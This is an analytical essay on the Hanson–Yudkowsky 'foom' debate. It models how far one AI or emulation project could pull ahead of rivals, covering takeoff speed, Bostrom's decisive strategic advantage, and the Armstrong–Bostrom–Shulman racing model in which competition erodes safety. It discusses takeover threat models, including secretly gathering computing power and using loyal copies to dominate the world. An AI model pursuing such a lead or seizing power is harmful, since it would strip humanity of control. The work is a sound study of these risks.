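Hanson thought firms accept leaks because they learn from other firms in return. In the 2011 debate, he said that a software company that settles in Silicon Valley has in effect agreed to let many of its secrets out as employees leave, while it hears other companies' secrets from the people it hires. Firms make the same trade when they send staff to conferences. A firm that shut itself off would lose access to what everyone else is finding out. Hanson made an exception for technology with a strong and immediate military use, especially during a total war, but he thought governments too often applied wartime secrecy to other things and damaged their own progress.

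Yudkowsky objected that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves, rather than deliberately trading it within closed groups. He saw Silicon Valley gossip as a lesser form of publication. He also distrusted the economic reasoning, since similar reasoning implies there should never be wars. The first objection does little to weaken Hanson's argument, because rivals catch up whether or not anyone intends it. The second is more serious, because a leading lab that expects an enormous prize might accept slower progress in exchange for secrecy.

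Someone in the audience also objected that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge. An engineer can leave with an idea but can't remember a million details. Hanson thought that ability lies mostly in accumulated content, so this difficulty in copying it could protect a leader. His theory still works if firms sell content to each other, or if they share enough standards that leaked content is immediately useful.

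Even in ordinary industries, good methods can spread slowly. Yudkowsky recalled a study, which he thought was by McKinsey, in which productivity varied fivefold between factories and the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business. Hanson had blogged about it that week. The study supports Hanson's view that a better producer doesn't quickly take over everything, but it's also a reason not to assume that competitors copy whatever works.

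Hanson added in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But a reader pointed out that the first two seem to go together, since an AI that can improve itself would probably make fast progress. If those two always coincided, the chance would be one in a hundred.

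### AlphaGo Zero and the size of advances

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned without human games, ran on four of Google's specialised chips and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It was simpler than the previous version, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson.

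Hanson expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human work on Go and played better without it. DeepMind also pulled ahead without relying on a market of specialised suppliers. In two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. He also acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing itself.

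Hanson replied that computers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected others. But he thought that an AI able to do most of the work in the economy would have to combine many tools in complicated ways, so whoever found the last one wouldn't be far ahead. He therefore considered one more tool little evidence either way, and preferred to look at how complex the broadest and strongest systems are. A reader thought he was dismissing real evidence, since DeepMind had improved its program by removing complexity.

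The development of language models suggests that both sides confused the simplicity of a design with the number of steps needed to improve it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was mostly one large network that could do many tasks, which seems to support the case for simple architecture. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred little things. A simple design can still take many small steps to improve, and the number of steps matters more for the gaps between labs than the simplicity of the design.

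In March 2018, Hanson also replied with a statistical argument that one big research advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how AI advances vary in size, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes. He thought two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

For example, suppose that advances as big as AlphaGo Zero arrive at random, averaging one a decade if Hanson is right and five a decade if Yudkowsky is. The chance of at least one in ten years is then 63% on Hanson's view and 99% on Yudkowsky's, so seeing at least one favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.6. Seeing at least two favours him by a factor of about 3.6. In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but he thought computer science had produced lumps like it for 70 years.

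Whether other labs could catch up matters as much as the size of the advance. Yudkowsky suggested that nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero because Google's chips weren't generally available, or because DeepMind had expertise that others lacked. Either barrier to copying could give a lab a long lead even when its advances are small.

### The citation test

Hanson also proposed a test of whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Bigger advances attract more citations, so in a lumpy field a few papers should collect an unusually large share of them. He cited a paper in *Science* which found that citations are distributed in nearly the same way across most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were much lumpier than other research, even for only the past five years, its citations should depart from this pattern, but Hanson expected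 them to fit it.

The main objection, which he added to the post himself, is that citations might reflect an advance's rank rather than its size. Suppose two fields each have ten advances, with sizes from 1 to 10 in the first field and sizes that double from one advance to the next in the second. The largest advance makes up 18% of the total in the first field and half in the second. If researchers always give the top paper 100 citations, the next one 50 and so on down the ranking, the two fields will have identical citation records.

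Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. But the *Science* paper describes a process in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many. Citation habits like that could produce much the same curve in every field, however large the underlying discoveries were.

The test could therefore provide much stronger evidence against Hanson's view than for it. An unusually unequal distribution of citations in machine learning would count against him, while an ordinary one might only show that citations are an imprecise measure. He later suggested looking at the value of patents, which seems more promising because dollar values measure size directly. It's unclear whether anyone has made either comparison for machine learning.

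Even a perfect measure of individual research advances might not show a sudden jump in what they can do together. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first nuclear bomb did nothing for its yield on their own, but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

### Small steps or quick copying

The gap between two labs tends to be larger when progress is lumpier, meaning that it comes in fewer, bigger steps. Suppose two labs each make 12 months of progress a year on average, in n equal steps that arrive at random. Each lab's progress over a year then has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 12/√n months. If the labs are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large. This grows with the square root of time, so after t years the typical gap is 12 × √(2t/n) months.

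| Steps per year | Progress in each step | Typical gap after one year | Typical gap after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 days | 1.7 months | About 4 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 8.5 months | About 21 months |

More competitors also narrow the gap between first and second, as Hanson noted in his 2008 list of factors. If the labs' progress follows a bell curve, having ten labs instead of two roughly halves that gap on average, but nearly triples the leader's margin over the average lab.

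If labs copy each other, and the lab that is behind can always close half of the remaining gap in four months, then labs that take four big steps a year will settle at a typical gap of about four months. Labs taking 100 small steps reach the same gap after six years without any copying. A four-month gap between two labs could therefore mean either that progress comes in small steps or that big steps spread quickly.

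Small steps also can't keep labs close if one of them is consistently faster. A lab that progresses 10% faster than its rival, perhaps because it has more money, will be about 7 months ahead after six years. With copying at the rate above, its average lead would level off at a little over two weeks. So if labs with unequal resources stay close for many years, copying is probably part of the reason.

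The difference matters if the labs start keeping secrets. If all copying stops among the labs that make big steps and sit 4 months apart, the typical gap grows to about 9 months after a year. Among the labs that make small steps and never copied each other, it grows only from about 4 months to 4.5 in the same period. A narrow gap is therefore less reassuring when it depends on leaks. To find out which kind of industry they face, observers could check whether individual labs make sudden jumps and how long rivals take to match them.

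### The industry Hanson's theory implies

Hanson came closer than Yudkowsky to describing an AI industry. In December 2008, he asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content, all competing for market share. He thought the whole sector might grow very quickly but found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. This implies that the best project would be only a little ahead of the next, and that people, ideas and components would move steadily between competitors. It would be strong evidence against his view if one lab stayed years ahead of every rival across most tasks because nobody could copy its main advance.

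Hanson gave a fuller picture in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where many suppliers sell gradually improving AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. He also wrote there that recent machine learning systems seemed "relatively close to each other in their abilities". He was describing systems that already existed, so the remark doesn't count as a forecast.

In the same post, he expected AI systems to be about as specialised as human workers, with firms competing by offering systems for different tasks, because he thought intelligence consists of many tools, few of them fully general. A few companies selling similar general-purpose models would fit his expectation of short leads but not of specialised systems. His theory is also vague about the number of firms, which depends mostly on cost.

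Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. His estimate depended partly on how lumpy he expected progress to be. If AI required a single discovery that would take 200 years on average, it would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year, whereas if it required 100 small steps of about two years each, it would take 200 years, give or take 20, and would almost certainly not arrive soon.

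AI has since advanced much faster than that. But Hanson's mistake was about how many steps remained and how quickly they would come, and small steps can come quickly. His account of competition between labs can therefore be right even if his forecast of the date is badly wrong. He did allow that brain emulation might give a single project a large and sudden lead, and he thought it more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first.

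## Brain emulation first: the last missing technology decides the lead

A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an em, would have the memories, skills and habits of the person whose brain was scanned. An em of a good accountant could do accounts on its first day, and its owner could make as many copies as the available computers could run. Nobody would have to understand how intelligence works to make an em, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read.

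Brain emulation needs three technologies. Scanners have to record a whole brain's cells and connections. Cell models have to capture what each type of cell does with the signals it receives, because a scan alone doesn't show this. Computers have to be powerful enough to run the emulation at a price somebody can pay. Emulation is impossible until all three exist, so the last to arrive determines when the first emulation can run. It also has a large effect on how far ahead the first project will be.

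### Dozens of long shots

Hanson described the race in *Emulations Go Foom*, posted on 22 November 2008. An em that costs more than any human worker has little direct use, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. If an attempt costs a trillion dollars and has a 1% chance of success, success must be worth a hundred trillion to justify it. Hanson thought the benefit to society might be that large, but he doubted that anyone in control of a trillion dollars would believe the promoters. Once an attempt costs less than a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try, even if imitators would later make most of the profit.

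Most of these projects would fail within a decade, because few investors put up with losses for longer. Eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, and investors would then put much more money into the race. Rivals with a very different approach would have to retool before they could copy the winner. But Hanson couldn't imagine many different approaches, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead".

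This estimate depends more on copying than on the number of groups. If fifty groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds but only a 9% chance that two or more do. The first group to succeed would therefore usually be the only one, and the others would get close by learning from it.

The leader would then try to make its em cheaper. Hanson expected its costs to fall easily by several factors of ten and then much more slowly, mostly through many small improvements. Some project would start selling ems once they cost well below the wages of some profession, even at the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators might take months or years to approve them, and customers would need time to reorganise their work. So different teams might be the first to build an em, the first to sell one, and the first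 to get costs very low.

Hanson expected great inequality from brain emulation. The winners might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he didn't see how one project could take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

### Shulman's cartel of copies

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in a series of comments and a post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He thought ems would make such a cartel easy to form. The first project could choose smart people with a shared ideology and the right expertise, and scan them. Instead of the thousands of experts previously for hire, there would be millions who all started out with the same aims. The project could test copies for loyalty and regularly return to saved versions to keep their values from drifting.

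Hanson answered that a profit-seeking project would choose people to emulate for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are rarely fanatically loyal. He added that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He later moved some way towards Shulman's view. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy run by ems, all the copies of one person form a clan whose members trust each other more than identical twins do now. Clans act together in finance, politics and wage bargaining, and about a thousand of them earn most of the wages. But Hanson still expected many clans in shifting coalitions, rather than one clan ruling the rest.

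Shulman also thought that governments would step in. Cheap ems would push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance, so he very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private firm. A state that already controlled much of the world's computing hardware could fill its server farms with loyal copies and be secure against both rebellion and invasion. Hanson told Shulman that his comments read like "crazy paranoid rants", and thought they were a theory of war more than of ems. He expected ems to displace competitors by being cheaper, as most new technologies do, and firms and countries to adopt them because it was profitable.

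Hanson and Shulman could both be right about a one-year lead and still disagree, because Hanson was asking how soon a rival could build a brain emulation, while Shulman was asking what the leader could do before then.

Shulman's third argument was that once an em cost less to run than a human engineer earned, the leading project could expand its research by copying its own best engineers instead of hiring. It could also run the copies fast enough to learn an unfamiliar field before a new employee could have started. The project would then be short of computers rather than experts. Up to that point, a few thousand people, many of them less able, would have been making good progress, so Shulman expected millions of copies of the best engineers to achieve much more.

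Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an em engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and customers would pay $100,000 for its work. If the project keeps that em for its own research, it gives up $100,000 of income, so the em's research may cost the project about as much as a rival pays for a human engineer.

The reasoning is sound for one em, but less so for a million. If the leader rented out a million em engineers, competition among them would push their price down towards $10,000, and rivals could hire them too. If it kept them all, it would lose the income, but its rivals would still depend on human researchers. Shulman argued that keeping them could be more profitable, because patents and secrets are insecure and a project that sold its technology would soon lose its monopoly. James Miller, another participant, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow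 all the money it needed. However, the rival still couldn't buy ems if nobody would sell them. The disagreement therefore depends on how long the leader could keep its design secret, and whether it would want to.

### How a head start grows or fades

Shulman put his argument about research into a small model. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that a project has spent on improving its ems. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing it has. The efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as the project learns. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

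ds/dt = h × e(s).

A project with 1,000 units of hardware and an efficiency of 2 has 2,000 em researchers and adds 2,000 researcher-years of knowledge a year. If that knowledge raises the efficiency to 3, the project adds 3,000 a year from then on.

Shulman didn't specify the form of e(s), and what happens to a head start depends on it. The table compares two projects with the same hardware, one of which started a year earlier.

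| How efficiency grows | How knowledge grows | The leader's knowledge compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root of s | As the square of time | 4 times as much when the leader has been going for two years, 1.2 times after eleven |
| In proportion to s | By steady doubling, say every three months | 16 times as much, permanently |
| As the square of s | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | If the leader's first doubling takes a year, its knowledge becomes infinite on paper after two, when the follower's has doubled once |

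The lead is one year in every row. In the first row it stops mattering much, but in the last the follower never gets a chance to use what it learns. Real projects would reach physical limits before their knowledge became infinite, but by then the leader might be able to stop the follower.

Hardware also matters a great deal. Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require a very specific function e(s), different for each amount of hardware. This is true only of doubling at a particular pace. If efficiency is proportional to knowledge, growth is steady with any amount of hardware, and more hardware makes it faster. With ten times as much hardware, knowledge doubles every nine days instead of every three months. That is about forty doublings a year, so a one-year lead amounts to a factor of about a trillion instead of 16. If only the leader gets the extra hardware, it keeps an advantage even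 in the square-root case, where a head start alone would fade. Shulman therefore had good reason to spend much of his post on how a project might get more computers, for example by selling music and games online without revealing who had made them, or by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires.

The model probably overstates how easily research scales up, because it assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Hanson later wrote that, in some measured cases, progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. If so, knowledge grows at the rate √(h × e), and the result in every row of the table is milder. Efficiency proportional to s then gives a head start that fades, and efficiency proportional to s² gives steady doubling instead of an explosion.

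The model also has no spillover, since each project learns only from its own researchers. Hanson expected leaks to limit any lead. We can't check this from the table, but it does suggest how quickly the leaks would have to come. A rival that gets the leader's methods after six months has lost little if growth is slow, but if knowledge doubles every nine days, those methods are already about twenty doublings out of date.

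### Hanson's concession

In the 2011 debate at Jane Street, Hanson admitted that one concrete scenario fitted Yudkowsky's worries much better than the others. In that scenario, computing is already very cheap when a project first gets a brain emulation to work, so the project can make a lot of them very fast.

This is partly because ems have a sharp threshold of their own. A model that is almost right produces only noise, until at some point it works as well as the person it copies. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling 90% of his phone number correctly, which doesn't get you 90% of him. A hundred similar projects might use technology from all over the world, and one of them would produce a working em after a year of extra work while the rest still had nothing to sell.

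How much the winner gains from being first depends on the price of computing. Suppose the hardware to run one em costs a billion dollars today and the price halves every two years. If scanning and cell models are already available, the richest project buys one em with its billion dollars, and a project with half the money follows two years later. The first em can do the work of only one person, and everybody has watched the price fall. If the cell models arrive twenty years late instead, the same billion dollars buys about a thousand ems on the first day.

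Hanson thought this second case relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when scanning and cell models were ready. If scanning came last, people could see its cost falling, and he imagined a big consortium forming to pay for the last scan once it was cheap enough. A breakthrough in cell models would be more disruptive if they came last, because nobody could predict when it would happen.

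*The Age of Em* has a similar list. If computers come last, the transition is broad and people see it coming. If scanning comes last, people also see it coming, but the transition is narrow. If cell models come last, the transition is narrow and unexpected. Late scanning therefore looks somewhat riskier than it did in 2011. A consortium might prevent one project from getting ahead of the others while still leaving out most of the world. Hanson recommended speeding up research on cell models, which makes sense if the aim is to keep them from coming last.

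Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a computer simulation to estimate how likely computing, neuroscience and scanning each were to be the last technology ready. The simulation, described in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), drew random values for the detail an emulation would need, the project's budget, the future price of computing and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. In 100,000 runs, computing came last 56% of the time, neuroscience 35% and scanning 8%. With a different set of historical data on computer prices, computing came last in only 32% of runs and neuroscience in 51%.

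Sandberg also calculated how many ems a million dollars would run at the moment of success. When computing came last, the number was never more than one. When another technology came last, the number was often below a thousand but could reach billions, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results. He wrote that much of the model just combines his own guesses. Even so, his results make it hard to agree with Hanson that cheap computing at the moment of success is a remote possibility. The dangerous order came up in a third to a half of the runs, and in those runs the public might have seen no progress for years and stopped paying attention.

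### From ems to other kinds of AI

The same reasoning applies to AI that isn't a copy of a brain. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from the common argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. Critics usually reply that people could have powerful hardware and still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

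Sandberg explained why the lead depends on which technology arrives last in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for extra copies. An intelligence explosion can then at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. Whoever finds them can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg expected strong first-mover advantages in that case, and a temptation to cut corners on safety.

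On this argument, AI that comes late is more likely to arrive suddenly and leave one project far ahead, though people who doubt that AI will come soon often find a late arrival reassuring. Sandberg thought it hard to make a coherent case for AI that comes both late and smoothly.

Hanson himself expected AI to arrive late and progress smoothly. These expectations may be compatible if, as he believed, intelligence is a collection of many tools, because no final idea would then put all the spare hardware to use at once. Each tool would use the cheap computing available when it arrived, and the economy would adjust before the next one. The argument that late software leads to a sudden jump applies best to something like an em, which is useless until complete.

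In 2008 Shulman asked why ems wouldn't build a superhuman AI almost at once if a million copies of the best researchers could run a thousand times faster than people. Hanson later answered mostly on grounds of cost. A million researchers at a million times human speed need as much hardware as a trillion ordinary ems, and the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on one field. He guessed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. By his estimate, the economy would then double about ten more times before AI caught up, which might take less than a year but would feel like centuries to the ems. He thought it very unlikely that the AI would then grow explosively in one small place.

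### The race without the ems

Ordinary AI came first. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes it as well on its way, with ems as distant as they were in 2008. The essay counts this only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, because Hanson had thought ems only slightly more likely to come first and both men were very unsure about dates. That is fair to what Hanson wrote in 2008, but he later became much more confident. In *The Age of Em* he gave the book at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in a later blog post he raised this to 80%. He hasn't abandoned the idea, and the Foresight Institute has a recording of his talk on it, *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026).

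The race Hanson described in 2008 looks more familiar today than the machines he expected it to produce. In that race, investors put billions into uncertain projects because the prize might be worth trillions. An early success attracts more money and competitors who learn from it, and much of the later work goes into making the product cheaper. Today's companies are also closely matched, as his short leads would suggest. He expected short leads because the prize was large, few approaches were workable, and there would be leaks. None of these reasons has much to do with brain emulation. Still, it would be too generous to count the post as a forecast of the AI industry, since Hanson was describing what would happen if a different technology arrived.

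Shulman expected governments to seize the technology. This hasn't happened with AI so far, and private companies still lead. But he was talking about machines that could already replace most workers, so his prediction hasn't really been tested.

The biggest difference is that AI has had no moment like the one when an em first works. A language model that gets many things wrong can still be worth paying for, so companies sold AI long before it was as capable as people, and rivals could see how good it was and try to match it. Hanson expected ems to arrive much more abruptly than improvements in other software. The AI industry is therefore an easier case for his theory than ems are. Companies that keep pace with each other while improving a product in public might not do so if success came all at once.

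By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, AI also seems to have taken the milder route, in which computing is scarce. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing used in machine learning doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and this growth was nearly always key to better performance. Developers used about as much hardware as they could afford, so there was no large surplus for whoever had the first good idea.

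But an em gets its skills from a person who has already learned them, while a language model has to learn from scratch, which takes far more computing than running a copy afterwards. Suppose training takes 10^26 operations spread over 100 days, and one running copy needs 10^14 operations a second. When training ends, the same machines can run more than 100,000 copies. So a lab that has spent all it can on computing may still have a large workforce on the day its model is finished. Like Shulman's em project, it could then choose between renting those workers out and using them to improve the next version.

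## Bostrom's race: the size of the lead against the speed of takeoff

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, treated the number of winners as the outcome of a race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a six-month head start can decide the race or matter very little, depending on how long the takeoff lasts. This let him leave open much of what Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about, including whether the winner would be a huge programme or a few people. Chapter 4 of the book covers how fast a takeoff would go, and chapter 5 covers who would come out ahead.

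### How fast a takeoff might go

Bostrom's takeoff starts when an AI roughly matches an ordinary adult with access to books and computers. It ends when the AI far exceeds humanity's combined intellectual ability. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to negotiate treaties and train new experts. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people could do little except carry out plans they had already made.

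He wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once an AI neared human level. If a single missing insight had held the field back, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but thousands of times faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. If the program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware.

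Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he allowed for an exception if the first human-level AI came from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers and could not cheaply add many more. Today's industry looks more like this exception. Developers also train language models on much of the internet from the start, so less new material remains that could cause a sudden jump in ability.

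The most important moment in Bostrom's account, and his version of the threshold, is the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

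Bostrom gave an example in which outside work alone doubles a system's ability every 18 months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much to its improvement as everyone else does, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. From there, its ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If two projects followed this curve six months apart and neither copied the other, the leader would be 26% more capable than the follower before the crossover, and about 260 times as capable by the time it had grown a thousandfold. With a one-month lead, it would be about 40 times as capable at that point.

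### The lead divided by the takeoff

A project with a decisive strategic advantage would have the power to dominate the world. It could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton might be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

Dividing a project's lead by the length of the takeoff gives a first estimate of whether one project will get that far. If the result is above 1, the leader finishes before the second project starts, while a result far below 1 means both go through most of the takeoff together. But takeoffs may speed up towards the end, which matters in a case Bostrom worked through. A project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches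 the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

The table applies a six-month lead to three lengths of takeoff. The last column assumes that the crossover comes three-quarters of the way through each takeoff, as in Bostrom's example.

| Length of takeoff | Six-month lead divided by takeoff | Where the second project is when the first finishes | Lead needed to finish before the second reaches the crossover |
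|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 26 | 25 weeks away from starting | About 2 days |
| One year | 0.5 | Halfway through, and 3 months short of the crossover | 3 months |
| Ten years | 0.05 | 95% of the way through in time, and 2 years past the crossover | 2.5 years |

The same lead therefore decides the race in the first row, probably decides it in the second, and does little to decide it in the third. Bostrom compared the second case to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them grows when the first reaches the top and starts down the other side.

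The fraction treats the lead as fixed, though followers can shorten it by copying. Bostrom again used cycling as an analogy. A rider just behind the leader is sheltered from the wind, but one who falls too far back loses the shelter. Similarly, a project that falls too far behind might no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to use them. Bostrom also thought an AI could keep secrets better than a company because it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire, but he noted that a thief could carry the AI away on a memory stick.

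### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom looked for evidence on the size of leads in six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. He described the lags he found as very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
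| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, but Bostrom measures the lag up to the first Soviet bomb that got most of its power from fusion.

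Bostrom concluded that a leading project's lead over its rivals typically lasts from a few months to a few years. A fast takeoff would be shorter than that, so two projects would almost never go through one at the same time. A slow takeoff would be longer, so several projects would probably go through it together. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

Under the stricter test in the last column of the earlier table, the record supports a single winner more strongly than this summary suggests. With a one-year takeoff, every lag except the one in human spaceflight would have been long enough to keep the follower from reaching the crossover in time. Even with a ten-year takeoff, three of the six would have been long enough.

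Six cases is a small sample, and all six come from military and space programmes that depended heavily on factories and test sites. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers had the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Large software projects might be closer still, but he found them hard to compare because companies release software in stages and rival products do different things.

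China once kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, but technological leads have become shorter over the centuries. Bostrom thought better surveillance and global trade might shorten them further. He didn't expect them to disappear, because some teams would have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that saw a better approach might still need many months to switch to it.

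### The gap between the first two teams

The number of teams matters too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety in an AI race, and Bostrom used its results in the book. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

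The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), because n random points divide a line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the gap between the two highest points is one of those pieces. The paper measures capability in points rather than months, but the same arithmetic applies to finishing dates. If teams finish at random times within a 36-month range, the first two finish 12 months apart on average with two teams, 6 months with five, and a little over 3 months with ten.

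The gap shrinks this quickly because the range of finishing times has a fixed minimum, and good teams bunch together near it. If finishing times follow a bell curve instead, as Bostrom assumed in a note to the book, the gap shrinks much more slowly, because there is always some chance of an exceptionally fast team.

In the model, a narrow gap makes the winner less careful. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe one, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's success. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and Δ is the gap between the first two. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it holds back. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so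 Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

With e and μ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that more information made the race more dangerous. The exact figures mean little, since they depend on the value chosen for μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, interprets μ as how hard the AI is to develop compared with how hard it is to make fully safe.

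The model assumes that the first AI is what matters, so it doesn't show that one team will dominate. Later work has kept the concern about safety, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the model for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### One winner in a gradual takeoff

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could come to dominate even in a gradual takeoff. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an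 advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

He thought a project could keep such a lead because spying and leaks wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a project wouldn't have to sell its technology to survive, since DeepMind's parent company kept funding it while it lost around a billion dollars a year.

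In Bostrom's scenario, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he said would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own conversion gives 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is 60 times faster, near the upper end of his range. His argument therefore works only if the lead is longer or the speed-up more extreme than the scenario suggests.

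Christiano objected in the comments that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its competitors and can't buy as much computing power. If its technology made it so much more productive, it could grow to dominate the world by selling products. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying that in an economy growing that fast, backers who could afford the leading project one year might look poor the next. Both thought a major state had a better chance than a company. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for one secretive project.

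Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that a company could avoid the choice between selling and hoarding a technology by selling access to it without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do much the same when they run their best models on their own computers and charge customers to use them. This weakens Christiano's objection, though competitors can still learn something by studying what the product does.

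Another objection concerned the project's initial size. A country that pulls 30 years ahead starts out as a large part of the world economy, but a project with a billion dollars a year is only about a hundred-thousandth of it and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Christiano had made a similar point in a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's reading group, estimating that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One participant replied that a project could steal resources or defeat the world's armies without first outgrowing the world economy. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs.

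Kokotajlo replied to the argument about size with the example of Hernán Cortés, who had less than a hundred-thousandth of the income of the region he conquered in Mexico, yet ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many local allies, and disease killed many of his opponents. The example shows that income is a poor measure of the power to conquer, but not that a small AI project would have that power.

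His later correction, that shared progress shortens a lead measured in time, weakens the original argument more than any of these comments do. In Bostrom's terms, the takeoff and the lead shorten together, so the ratio between them hardly changes until the leader passes the crossover.

### When a lead is decisive

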